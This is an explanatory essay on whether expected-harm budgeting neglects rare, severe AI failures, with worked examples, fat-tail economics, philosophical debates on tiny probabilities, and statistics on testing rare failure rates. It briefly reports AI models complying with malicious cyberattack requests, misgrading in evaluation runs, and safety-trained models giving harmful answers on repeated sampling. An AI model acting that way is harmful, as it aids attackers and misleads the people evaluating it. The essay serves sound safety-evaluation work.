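# Does expected-harm budgeting neglect rare, severe AI failures?

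## What is expected-harm budgeting?

Expected-harm budgeting divides a fixed safety budget among the possible failures of an AI system. A planner estimates how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do, multiplies the two to get its expected harm, and spends each additional dollar where it reduces expected harm most. Developers, regulators and funders all face some version of this choice because they can't afford to test for and guard against every danger. The common worry about the method is that it spends too little on failures that almost never happen but would be disastrous.

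The idea is older than its use on AI, and its strongest support comes from public health. A report from the NCPA, an American think tank, describes how a Harvard team gathered the costs and effects of 185 life-saving measures in the United States. Together they cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about 1,230,000 years of life. That reallocation was hypothetical, and it relied on measures whose effects researchers could estimate. Some funders do work this way. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how the grant-maker Open Philanthropy tries to divide its money so that the last dollar spent in each area does the same amount of good.

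### The terms

The term "failure mode" comes from engineering, where *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) defines it as any means by which a component or process step could fail to do its job, such as a bearing that cracks. Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis score each failure mode for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns against applying this technique to AI. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates their makers can measure, while software fails because of flaws in its design. For an AI system, a failure mode is therefore better understood loosely, as a distinct way the system can go wrong, such as paying a wrong refund or helping with a major cyberattack. The system may help with a cyberattack without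 malfunctioning, by doing what a malicious user asks.

Severity is the size of the harm if the failure occurs. *AI Harmonics* (2025) cites a definition from MITRE, an American research organisation, that covers damage to anything from a single person's assets to society at large. Measuring severity in money makes very different harms comparable, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) reports that the European Commission thought it impossible to put a monetary value on the Act's effects on fundamental rights. A total calculated in money leaves out harms like these unless they are assessed separately.

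Expected harm is probability times severity, summed over the possible sizes of harm. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* uses a yearly probability and a loss in euros, so the result is in euros per year. The period should be stated because the probability depends on it. Suppose an AI agent handles 100 million requests a year and gets 10,000 refunds wrong. Its chance of error is 1 in 10,000 per request, but it is certain to make errors over a year. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a provider can make the same system look safer or more dangerous by choosing whether to report the probability per request or per year.

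The money is split between evaluation and mitigation. An evaluation budget pays for finding and measuring failures, which provides information about a risk. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) includes among its costs the design of the test and its datasets, and the computing, time and staff needed to run it. A mitigation budget pays for safeguards, monitoring or human review that make failures less likely or less harmful. Expected-harm budgeting starts once someone has fixed the total for both. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) discusses how large that total should be for computing power.

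### Srivastava and Sah's formula and rule

For AI systems that act with little supervision, Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, break the expected loss from a single decision into three factors:

E[loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, a) × E[S | H]

Here F is a failure, H is harm, S is severity, and a is the degree of automation, from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure causes harm, and the average severity of that harm. The worked example is an invented lender whose AI processes 1,000 credit applications a month. The AI errs on 3% of them, and each harmful error costs $50,000. If 85% of errors go through unchecked, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application, or $1.275 million a month. If human reviewers let only 15% through, the expected loss falls to $225,000 a month,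 even though the AI still errs on 3% of applications.

The formula assumes that harm occurs only after a failure, so it would miss the cyberattack case unless the planner counts the model's compliance as a failure. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a later paper by the first author alone, keeps the formula for harm from failures and adds separate terms for misuse and for harm from systems that work as intended.

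The budgeting rule follows from the formula. A developer can spend money on making failures rarer or on catching them before they do damage. Srivastava and Sah show that the best split equalizes the marginal return, meaning the expected loss removed by the next dollar, across the two. If a dollar removed more expected loss in one use than in the other, moving it there would lower the total. The rule relies on diminishing returns, with each further dollar achieving less than the one before. Without them, the marginal returns can also be equal at a bad split.

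Srivastava and Sah prove the rule for two uses of money within one system. Extending it to several failure modes also requires that the total expected loss equal the sum of the expected losses from each mode. Srivastava notes that this holds whether or not the failures are independent, as long as nobody counts a loss twice.

These results are mathematical, and Srivastava and Sah leave empirical testing to others. Their one historical case shows how unreliable the inputs can be. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software update. Srivastava and Sah treat that loss as the expected loss, assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure causes harm, and calculate that each update had a 98% chance of failure. But the $440 million loss is a single outcome, not an average, so the calculation would give 98% even if only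 one such update in a thousand failed.

### Three failures with the same expected harm

A small invented example makes the rule concrete. A developer faces three failures:

| Failure | How often | Loss each time | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (frequent, mild) | 10,000 incidents a year | $1,000 | $10 million |
| B (occasional) | 10% chance a year | $100 million | $10 million |
| C (rare, severe) | 1-in-10,000 chance a year | $100 billion | $10 million |

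The last column is the same for all three, but their effects over a decade would be very different. A would cost about $100 million through small, steady losses. B would have roughly a 65% chance of happening at least once, and C would have a 99.9% chance of never happening.

Suppose that spending $x million on any one of them multiplies its expected harm by e^(−x/2), where e is about 2.718. Each million then removes 39% of the remaining harm. The budget is $6 million.

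The first dollar spent on any of the failures removes $5 of expected harm. After x million dollars have been spent on a failure, the next dollar removes $5e^(−x/2) of expected harm. This return is the same for all three failures only when they receive equal amounts, so the rule allocates $2 million to each. The expected harm from each failure then falls to $10 million × e^(−1), about $3.7 million, and the total falls from $30 million to about $11.0 million. Another dollar spent on any of the three would then remove about $1.84 of expected harm.

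No other split leaves less expected harm. However the developer divides the $6 million, the product of the three multipliers is e^(−3). Three positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Splitting the money evenly between A and B alone leaves $14.5 million of expected harm, and putting it all into A leaves $20.5 million.

C's rarity does not affect its share of the budget. C gets a third of the money because it carries a third of the expected harm and is assumed to respond to spending just as A and B do. That assumption is optimistic, since a developer can observe a fall in refund errors more easily than a fall in a 1-in-10,000 chance, which can't be observed directly. If C's $2 million works by making the event less likely, the yearly chance drops to about 1 in 27,000, but the loss if the event happens is still $100 billion.

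### What counts as neglect

A failure mode is neglected when it gets less mitigation money than it would if its full harm to society were correctly estimated. A low allocation doesn't by itself show neglect. For example, if no known measure would make C less likely or less harmful, C should get no mitigation money.

A developer can follow the rule exactly and still neglect C by underestimating its probability. If the developer puts the yearly chance of C at 1 in a million when the true figure is 1 in 10,000, C's expected harm appears to be $100,000. The first dollar spent on C then seems to remove five cents of harm, while another dollar spent on A or B still removes more than a dollar of harm after each has received $3 million. The developer therefore spends the whole budget on A and B, which leaves a true expected harm of $14.5 million instead of $11.0 million.

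The complaint that expected-harm budgeting neglects rare disasters can mean at least three things: that the rule itself underweights them, that the estimates fed into it do, or that the people applying it do.

The case against the rule goes back at least to Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which objects to defining risk as probability times consequence. The product equates a rare, very damaging event with a common, mild one, when they are "clearly not the same thing at all". Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe a risk by listing what can happen, how likely each event is and how bad it would be. Such a list would show that A, B and C are very different. But this is an argument about how to describe risk, and two very different dangers can still have an equal claim to the next dollar of spending. Gasiola and colleagues bring the objection closer to decisions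 by describing a "blind spot" in which a regulator who sorts AI systems by expected risk places one with a tiny chance of extreme harm in the lowest class. To argue from this that the rule neglects rare, severe failures, a critic has to say what the average leaves out, for instance that one loss of $100 billion does more damage than 100 million losses of $1,000.

Someone who blames the neglect of rare, severe failures on the inputs can still accept the budgeting rule. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that people may dismiss improbable events as unrealistic, which in a budget amounts to assigning them a probability of zero. An analyst who relies only on observed frequencies also assigns zero probability to anything that has not happened yet. The expected harm is then zero, even for a failure that would cause $100 billion in harm.

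The people who estimate harm may also have reasons to prefer a low number. Gasiola and colleagues warn that AI providers who assess their own systems could gain by collecting less data, since a harm nobody has observed can be recorded as having zero probability. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, traces the mishandling of rare catastrophes to human psychology and to weak deterrence of those who cause them. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. If they are right about governments, low spending suggests that officials are not following cost-benefit analysis, which is some evidence against blaming the method itself.

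The remedy depends on which of these is true. If the rule is faulty, the remedy is a different rule or an exception, such as a ring-fenced fund, which reserves money for a single purpose. If the estimates are bad, the remedy is better evidence. If the problem is the people applying the rule, a new formula will change little unless their incentives also change.

### Untested and unmitigated failures

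An unmitigated failure is one that nobody has paid to prevent or contain. The developer may know its probability and severity well and have decided that the money would prevent more harm elsewhere. An untested failure is one that nobody has measured, so the number in the budget is a guess, which the rule treats the same as a measurement. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing what to test, cautions that a scenario given few trials because it has shown no failures is "unexamined", not safe.

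A failure can have either problem without the other. A company may have installed a safeguard against C but never attacked it to see whether it holds. For this reason, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for testing models without their safeguards, to measure how much danger would remain if the safeguards failed, and with them, to check whether they work.

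Testing also helps in a different way from mitigation. A test doesn't change how likely C is, but it is useful because it leads to better decisions. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information, which *The Last Expectation* (2026) defines as the expected reduction in cost from being able to act on what one learns.

The three failures can show the size of the effect. Suppose the developer's 1-in-10,000 figure for C reflects two equally likely possibilities, that C has a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 or that it cannot happen at all. Without a test, the best plan is still to spend $2 million on each failure, which leaves $11.0 million of expected harm. Now suppose a perfect test could settle the question, although real tests of very rare failures are far from perfect. If C is possible, the developer spends about $2.9 million on it, and $13.9 million of expected harm remains. If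 C is impossible, A and B get $3 million each, and $4.5 million remains. The average is $9.2 million, so the test reduces expected harm by about $1.9 million. If the test has to be paid for out of the same $6 million, it is worth buying at any price up to about $980,000.

A weaker test may be worth nothing. If only strong evidence would stop a developer from releasing a model, a few trials that cannot supply such evidence will not change the decision. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) discusses a result by the economists Radner and Stiglitz, who showed that under fairly general conditions the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. There are exceptions, and *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) finds that whether returns diminish depends on how one measures the amount of information. Where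 the result holds, the equal-returns rule can mislead because the first dollar of testing may achieve nothing, unlike the first dollar of mitigation in the example, which is the most productive one. A planner who looks only at the next dollar would then never start a test that is well worth its full price.

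## With correct numbers, does expected harm neglect rare, severe failures?

If the developer in the three-failure example knows every probability and loss exactly, the budgeting rule has no bias against C. When a failure becomes ten times rarer and ten times more damaging, its expected harm stays the same, and so does the harm that the next dollar removes. C could become a 1-in-a-million chance of losing $10 trillion and would still get $2 million. Risk-averse rules deliberately give catastrophes extra weight, but a planner who uses expected harm counts a lost dollar the same whether it comes from a wrong refund or a $100 billion disaster.

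### When the tail dominates

In the example, C can cause only one size of loss. Suppose it could also cause losses of $1 trillion, $10 trillion or $100 trillion. Its expected harm then depends on how fast the probability falls as the loss grows. Each tenfold increase in the loss makes it 100 times rarer in the thin-tailed version below, but only five times rarer in the heavy-tailed version.

| Loss | Yearly chance, thin tail | Expected harm | Yearly chance, heavy tail | Expected harm |
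|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1 million | $1 million | 1 in 50,000 | $20 million |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 100 million | $100,000 | 1 in 250,000 | $40 million |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | $10,000 | 1 in 1.25 million | $80 million |
| Total | | $11.1 million | | $150 million |

A planner who left out everything above $100 billion would miss only a tenth of the expected harm with the thin tail, but 93% with the heavy tail. With the heavy tail, more than half of the expected harm comes from an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 1.25 million.

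If spending on C shrinks all four risks in the same proportion as before, the rule now puts $5.6 million of the $6 million into C and about $200,000 each into A and B. A correct calculation can therefore strongly favour a rare, severe failure. A planner who stopped the list at $100 billion would give C only $2 million, but that mistake would come from the estimate of harm.

### The dismal theorem

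The heavy-tailed total is finite because the list of losses ends at $100 trillion. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) asked what happens when nobody knows where such a list should end. His example was climate change, but he included "runaway computer systems" among comparable dangers.

Weitzman measures harm in welfare instead of money. In his model, society consumes 1 unit today and c units in about two centuries, after subtracting any damage. An extra unit of future consumption is worth c^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, which he considers plausible, halving consumption makes each extra unit four times as valuable. He calculates how much present consumption society would give up for one guaranteed future unit. This amount is the expected value of c^(−η) times a discount factor, and it rises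 as very poor futures become more likely.

Let y be the natural logarithm of c, so that ruin corresponds to a very large negative y. If y follows a normal distribution and society knows its spread, the price is finite, because the value of an extra unit grows exponentially as y falls, but the tail of the distribution shrinks faster.

In practice society has to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, n, and prior beliefs whose strength Weitzman labels k. Averaging over the spreads that are still possible turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails. The probability of a very negative y now shrinks only as a power of |y|, roughly |y|^−(n+k), while the value of an extra unit still grows exponentially as y falls. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the price is infinite. More observations make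 the tail thinner, but the price stays infinite for any finite number of them.

Weitzman puts a floor under consumption, representing something like the death of civilization, so that the price is finite rather than literally infinite. The floor depends on a parameter λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. With η = 2 the floor is 1/(1 + λ), so a λ of 1,000 puts it at about a thousandth of present consumption. By the dismal theorem, the price still grows without limit as λ increases, for any n and k. The answer to a cost-benefit question can then depend mainly on λ, which nobody knows.

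In one of his numerical examples, λ = 1,000 and η = 2. A society that consumes c then has a welfare of 1,001 − 1/c, and an extinct society has a welfare of zero. At present consumption (c = 1), welfare is 1,000, so a 0.5% chance of extinction lowers expected welfare by 5. Cutting consumption to a sixth also lowers welfare by 5, so society would give up to 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. If λ were 100, the figure would be 33%.

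The theorem holds only if people stay averse to risk however poor they become, prior beliefs don't effectively rule out very large spreads, and the danger has no known limit. Weitzman accepts that fat tails matter much less when a harm can reach only a small part of society's assets. Many AI failures are limited in this way. For example, an agent that issues refunds can't lose more than the accounts it can reach. The theorem's infinity comes from the enormous value of people's last bit of consumption. It doesn't arise if a planner counts harm in dollars, as in the three-failure example, because nobody can lose more than everything they have.

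Evidence also helps, because for any fixed λ the price approaches its true value as observations accumulate. Weitzman worries less about asteroids than about the climate partly because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions. A new kind of AI system has no comparable record, so by his reasoning its distribution of harms should keep a fat tail. He does not claim to know how much extra caution the theorem justifies. He warns equally against abandoning cost-benefit analysis because of it and against treating λ as just another number to look up.

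### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem's conditions fail in a wide range of uncertain situations. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) distinguished two ways in which extreme events can matter. Under weak tail dominance they change the answer a lot, but it converges as the analyst includes rarer and rarer events, whereas under strong tail dominance it never does. He illustrates this with a building code for an earthquake zone. Planning for the once-in-a-century earthquake might mean keeping buildings 100 metres from the fault. If planning for rarer earthquakes increases the distance to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and so on without limit, there is no best code, but often the distance stops increasing.

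A fat tail alone is not enough to produce the dismal result, which also depends on society's aversion to risk, η. In a simplified model, Nordhaus assumes that the probability density of very low consumption, c, is proportional to c^m, where a larger m means a thinner tail. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite as long as η is less than m + 1.

To find out how fat the tail is in practice, Nordhaus examined ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than 50% made up about 1% of these changes. He fitted a Pareto distribution, the standard model of a fat tail, to the disasters and used a parameter of 3 as an illustration. With that parameter, the dismal theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than people normally show.

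The safety margin is smaller than this suggests. The parameter he fitted describes the cumulative probability of a fall, which has an exponent one higher than the density in his formula, so the threshold for risk aversion should be 3. For falls of more than 70%, he estimated the parameter at only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75, which is uncomfortably close to the risk aversion of 2 that Weitzman considers plausible. The record also consists of wars, commodity slumps and other disasters that left a national economy to measure, so it provides little evidence about the chance of an event that would leave none.

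Nordhaus also objects to treating ruin as infinitely bad. Under the original welfare function, without a floor, a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^−1,000,000. Real societies tolerate risks that small, so he would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. Weitzman's floor already does this, so their remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can say how bad ruin is. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answers the complaint about extreme results by pointing out that Nordhaus uses the same kind of welfare function in his own models, so if its shape matters this much, Nordhaus's conclusions are fragile too.

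For a safety budget, the most important objection to the dismal theorem is that it describes how bad the prospects are without considering how much a policy would improve them, and a planner needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. Nordhaus points out that if no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they are irrelevant to choosing a policy, even if they dominate the expected loss. The same would be true of C if no safeguard worked against it.

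*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who uses expected welfare to weigh explosive growth from AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task against the risk that such AI wipes out humanity. Even if the risk is low, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce it, and if nothing can reduce it to zero, the planner may prefer not to build the AI. That preference can reverse if welfare rises without limit as people get richer, because a rich enough future then outweighs a chance of extinction, but the planner still pays heavily for safety. These findings depend on advanced AI taking over key decisions, an assumption that many people dispute. If it holds, expected-value reasoning does not neglect catastrophe, because it supports spending more to prevent it.

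### Could tiny probabilities absorb the whole budget?

The same arithmetic also leads to the opposite complaint, that the rule spends too much on rare, severe failures. Suppose a colleague adds a fourth failure to the developer's list, with a yearly chance of one in a billion and a harm of $10^18, or thousands of years of world output. Its expected harm is $1 billion a year. If it responds to spending as A, B and C do, the rule gives it the entire $6 million. Even the last of those dollars removes about $25 of expected harm, while the first dollar spent on A would remove $5. Lowering the fourth failure's probability would not protect funding for the other three, because the colleague could always imagine a larger harm.

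Philosophers call the willingness to accept such conclusions fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as the view that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some benefit is so large that getting it with that probability would be better than the guaranteed one. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, states the counterpart for harms: for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

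In Wilkinson's main example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bed nets and save one life for certain, or fund research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson too finds it counterintuitive that the research is the better choice, but he thinks people's intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one experiment he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance.

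His simplest argument for fanaticism compares a series of options, the first of which saves one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better. A very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more lives seems better again. Enough of these steps lead to a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number of people. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last option is better than the first.

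Wilkinson concedes that someone could refuse one of the steps, so he also argues that people who reject fanaticism must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide between gambles. He argues that their rankings must also depend on remote events that their choice cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, build a similar chain but do not settle on a solution. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night. Making all the trades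 looks mad, even though each one looked sensible.

Any theory of how to value uncertain prospects has an unattractive implication here. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that the whole series of trades is worth making, and timid if it implies that one of the trades is not, however much bigger the prize gets. The remaining option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. But then a planner who compares budgets two at a time may never find a best one.

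Recklessness has problems beyond the devil's bargain. Beckstead and Thomas argue that it conflicts with plausible principles about when one gamble is clearly better than another, and implies that any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any guaranteed finite one. Even someone who gives recklessness only some credence ends up acting recklessly if they handle doubt about moral theories by maximizing expected utility.

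Timidity usually relies on an upper limit to how much outcomes can matter. If wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the world's total value might already be close to the limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would then count for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on badness, since extra years of bad life do not seem to become any less bad. A safety budget with such a limit would neglect severe failures. If a $100 billion disaster were already near the limit, a planner would see little reason to prevent it from becoming a $10 trillion one.

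The philosopher Bradley Monton avoids the problem by ignoring very small probabilities. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that maximizing expected value works well over a very long run of gambles, but that people live only once, and too briefly for the rare wins to occur. Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed in a 1714 letter that people treat very small probabilities as zero.

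Wilkinson finds this reasonable for choices about one's own life. But how well the world goes depends on decisions by countless people, and across all those decisions, rare outcomes do occur. The three-failure example supports his point. A single developer with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of C will probably never experience it, but if 100 developers run that risk independently, the chance that at least one causes the disaster is about 1% a year. If they all ignored risks below 1 in 1,000, none of them would spend anything on preventing it.

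A threshold also makes decisions depend on how people describe the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas observe that "ten years of happy life" can be described as one likely outcome or a great many unlikely ones, because the ten years could go in many slightly different ways. A planner could likewise have B ignored by splitting its 10% chance into thousands of slightly different incidents, each below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas suggest discounting only the very worst and very best cases in the whole range of outcomes, so that those cases only break ties. This stops planners from getting B ignored by relabelling it, but C is among the worst cases. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, C would influence the budget only when two plans were otherwise equal.

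This dispute matters less for C than it might appear to, because the philosophers' cases involve chances like one in 10^21. C's yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, roughly an American's yearly chance of dying in a road accident, and spending money on a risk of that size doesn't require fanaticism. Philosophers don't agree on how to treat the colleague's one-in-a-billion failure. A planner can still ask, following Nordhaus's point about policy, whether $6 million would change the probability at all. For harms so remote, the estimate of what the money achieves is likely to be as speculative as the estimate of the harm.

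### Remedies that come in lumps

Some safeguards do nothing until they are complete, just as a very small test may be worth nothing. For example, a monitoring team that covers only office hours may do little against an attacker who can wait until night. Suppose that spending less than $3 million on C achieves nothing, but spending $3 million cuts its expected harm by 90%, from $10 million to $1 million. A and B respond to spending as before.

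If a planner allocates the budget one dollar at a time, the first dollar removes $5 of harm if spent on A or B and none if spent on C. Each later dollar also removes more harm from A or B than from C, so C never gets enough money to pass the threshold. A and B end up with $3 million each, which leaves $14.5 million of expected harm, as before. If the planner instead buys the whole remedy for C, A and B get $1.5 million each. The remaining harm is then 2 × $10 million × e^(−0.75) plus $1 million, or about $10.4 million.

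In this case the planner has every number right, but C still gets nothing because the planner considers only where to spend the next dollar. The error is in this method, not in the goal of minimizing expected harm, which funding C would serve better. The planner could avoid the error by comparing complete budgets. Moving $3 million from A and B to C would add about $5 million to the combined expected harm from A and B but remove $9 million from C's. C's remedy would be worth buying at any price up to about $4.4 million.

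The best allocation also depends on the size of the budget. If the developer had only $3 million, spending it all on C would leave $21 million of expected harm, and splitting it between A and B would leave $19.4 million. C should get nothing until the total budget reaches about $3.6 million, and above that it should get the full $3 million at once. A developer whose budget grows a little each year could easily miss this threshold if it considers only how to spend each year's increase.

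Rarity itself does not cause this trap. If A's remedy were the lumpy one, A would get nothing. Rare, severe failures would fall into the trap more often only if their remedies tended to be lumpier. That seems plausible where a safeguard has to block every route to a disaster, but it does not follow from the arithmetic.

### Catastrophes too large to judge one at a time

A government can also go wrong by applying a cost-benefit test to each catastrophe separately, even if it knows all the costs and benefits. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this can happen when preventing a catastrophe costs a noticeable share of everything a society consumes.

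Martin and Pindyck's simplest example has two catastrophes, both certain to happen at a known future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption at that date. Consumption is 1 today, and at the later date it will be 1 if neither catastrophe happens, 1/2 if one does, and 1/4 if both do. Martin and Pindyck measure welfare as −(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later), which corresponds to a risk aversion of 2. If society does nothing, welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5.

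Averting one catastrophe at no cost would raise welfare to −(1 + 2) = −3. Society could then give up 40% of its consumption, now and in the future, before welfare fell back to −5, because −3/0.6 = −5. Averting either catastrophe is therefore worth 40% of consumption. Suppose averting each one costs 35%. Both projects pass the cost-benefit test, so a government that judges them separately would carry out both.

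| Choice | Calculation | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | −(1 + 4) | −5.00 |
| Avert one | −(1 + 2) / 0.65 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | −(1 + 1) / 0.65² | −4.73 |

Averting exactly one catastrophe is best, though averting both is better than doing nothing. With both ahead, the future looks so poor that averting one is worth 40% of consumption. Once society has averted one, the future looks richer, and averting the other is worth only 33% of remaining consumption, less than the 35% it costs.

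Judging these projects one at a time leads a government to spend too much on catastrophes, which is the opposite of neglect. It can also lead a government to choose the wrong projects. In another example from Martin and Pindyck, the benefit of averting one catastrophe far exceeds the cost, while the benefits of averting two others exceed their costs by less. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first. But the best policy is to avert the other two and not the first. A government that started with the most worthwhile project and then considered the rest would miss this policy.

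These results depend on the size of the projects. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in the working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes*, note that if all the costs and benefits in the three-catastrophe example were small enough, society should avert all three. A developer's $6 million is a negligible share of a society's consumption, and even C's $100 billion loss is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Spending on A therefore does not change how much a dollar of harm from C matters. The three failures do compete for a fixed budget, but the equal-returns rule already accounts for that.

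The problem arises when many small projects add up to a large one, or when a government considers a measure as large as halting AI development. Giving up the growth that AI might bring could reduce future consumption by a large share. The government would then have to weigh that measure together with its plans for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, because each affects the value of the others.

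## Can tests measure failures that almost never happen?

The three-failure example gives the probability of each failure. A real developer has to estimate these probabilities, and the obvious way is to run the system many times and count the failures. This works for A, which happens 10,000 times a year. A much rarer failure usually won't appear in the tests at all, and how much a developer can conclude from that depends on the number of tests.

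### What a clean record shows

Suppose that each test has the same unknown chance, p, of producing a failure, and that the tests are independent. The chance that n tests in a row all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

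p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to bound a failure rate when n tests produce no failures. If the true rate were above 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. A hundred tests without a failure support only the claim that the rate is below about 3%, and it takes about three million to support the claim that it is below one in a million. If each test cost a dollar, three million of them would use up half of the developer's $6 million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the one-in-a-million claim would then need about 4.7 million tests.

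The true rate may lie just below the bound or a billion times lower. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "Zero is not a rate". Their examples include OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which lists a certain kind of misbehaviour in 0.0% of samples, and a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, 2,800 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 930.

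Whether a rate is low enough depends on how heavily people use the system. If a model answers N queries a day, the expected number of failures a day is N × p, and the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−Np). Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a million queries a day and a failure rate of one in a million. That produces one failure a day on average, and a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. The most popular models answer billions of queries a day. At one billion, the bounds look like this:

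| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

To rule out more than one failure a day, the developer would have to test the model on as many queries as it answers in three days. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release.

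C is far out of range. To support a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000 from clean records alone, the developer would need 30,000 years' worth of realistic traffic without the disaster. A test can instead count an earlier, more common event, such as an answer that would help with a cyberattack. In Srivastava and Sah's formula, that count gives the chance of a failure, but not the chance that a failure leads to harm or the size of that harm. A developer usually has to turn to experts for those.

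Less extreme errors are common enough to count directly. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the errors of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found between about 3,000 and 63,000 severe errors per million queries, depending on the model. A few thousand queries are enough to find some at those rates. The paper also fits a curve to how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse, but says the curve is not calibrated for extrapolation, so counting severe errors doesn't reliably show how many far worse ones to expect.

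### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Many safety tests send a model a large number of requests and record one answer to each. But a language model normally picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell and colleagues measured how much testers miss by recording only one answer per request.

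The researchers gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five small open models that had been through safety training. None of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. They first recorded one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most probable next token. They then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, more than three million per model, and used another AI model to judge which were harmful.

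| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer each time has a 63% chance of being counted.

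False alarms by the judge could inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests at least once, even if the model never misbehaved. But the actual judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain Llama's 74%, unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's answers more often.

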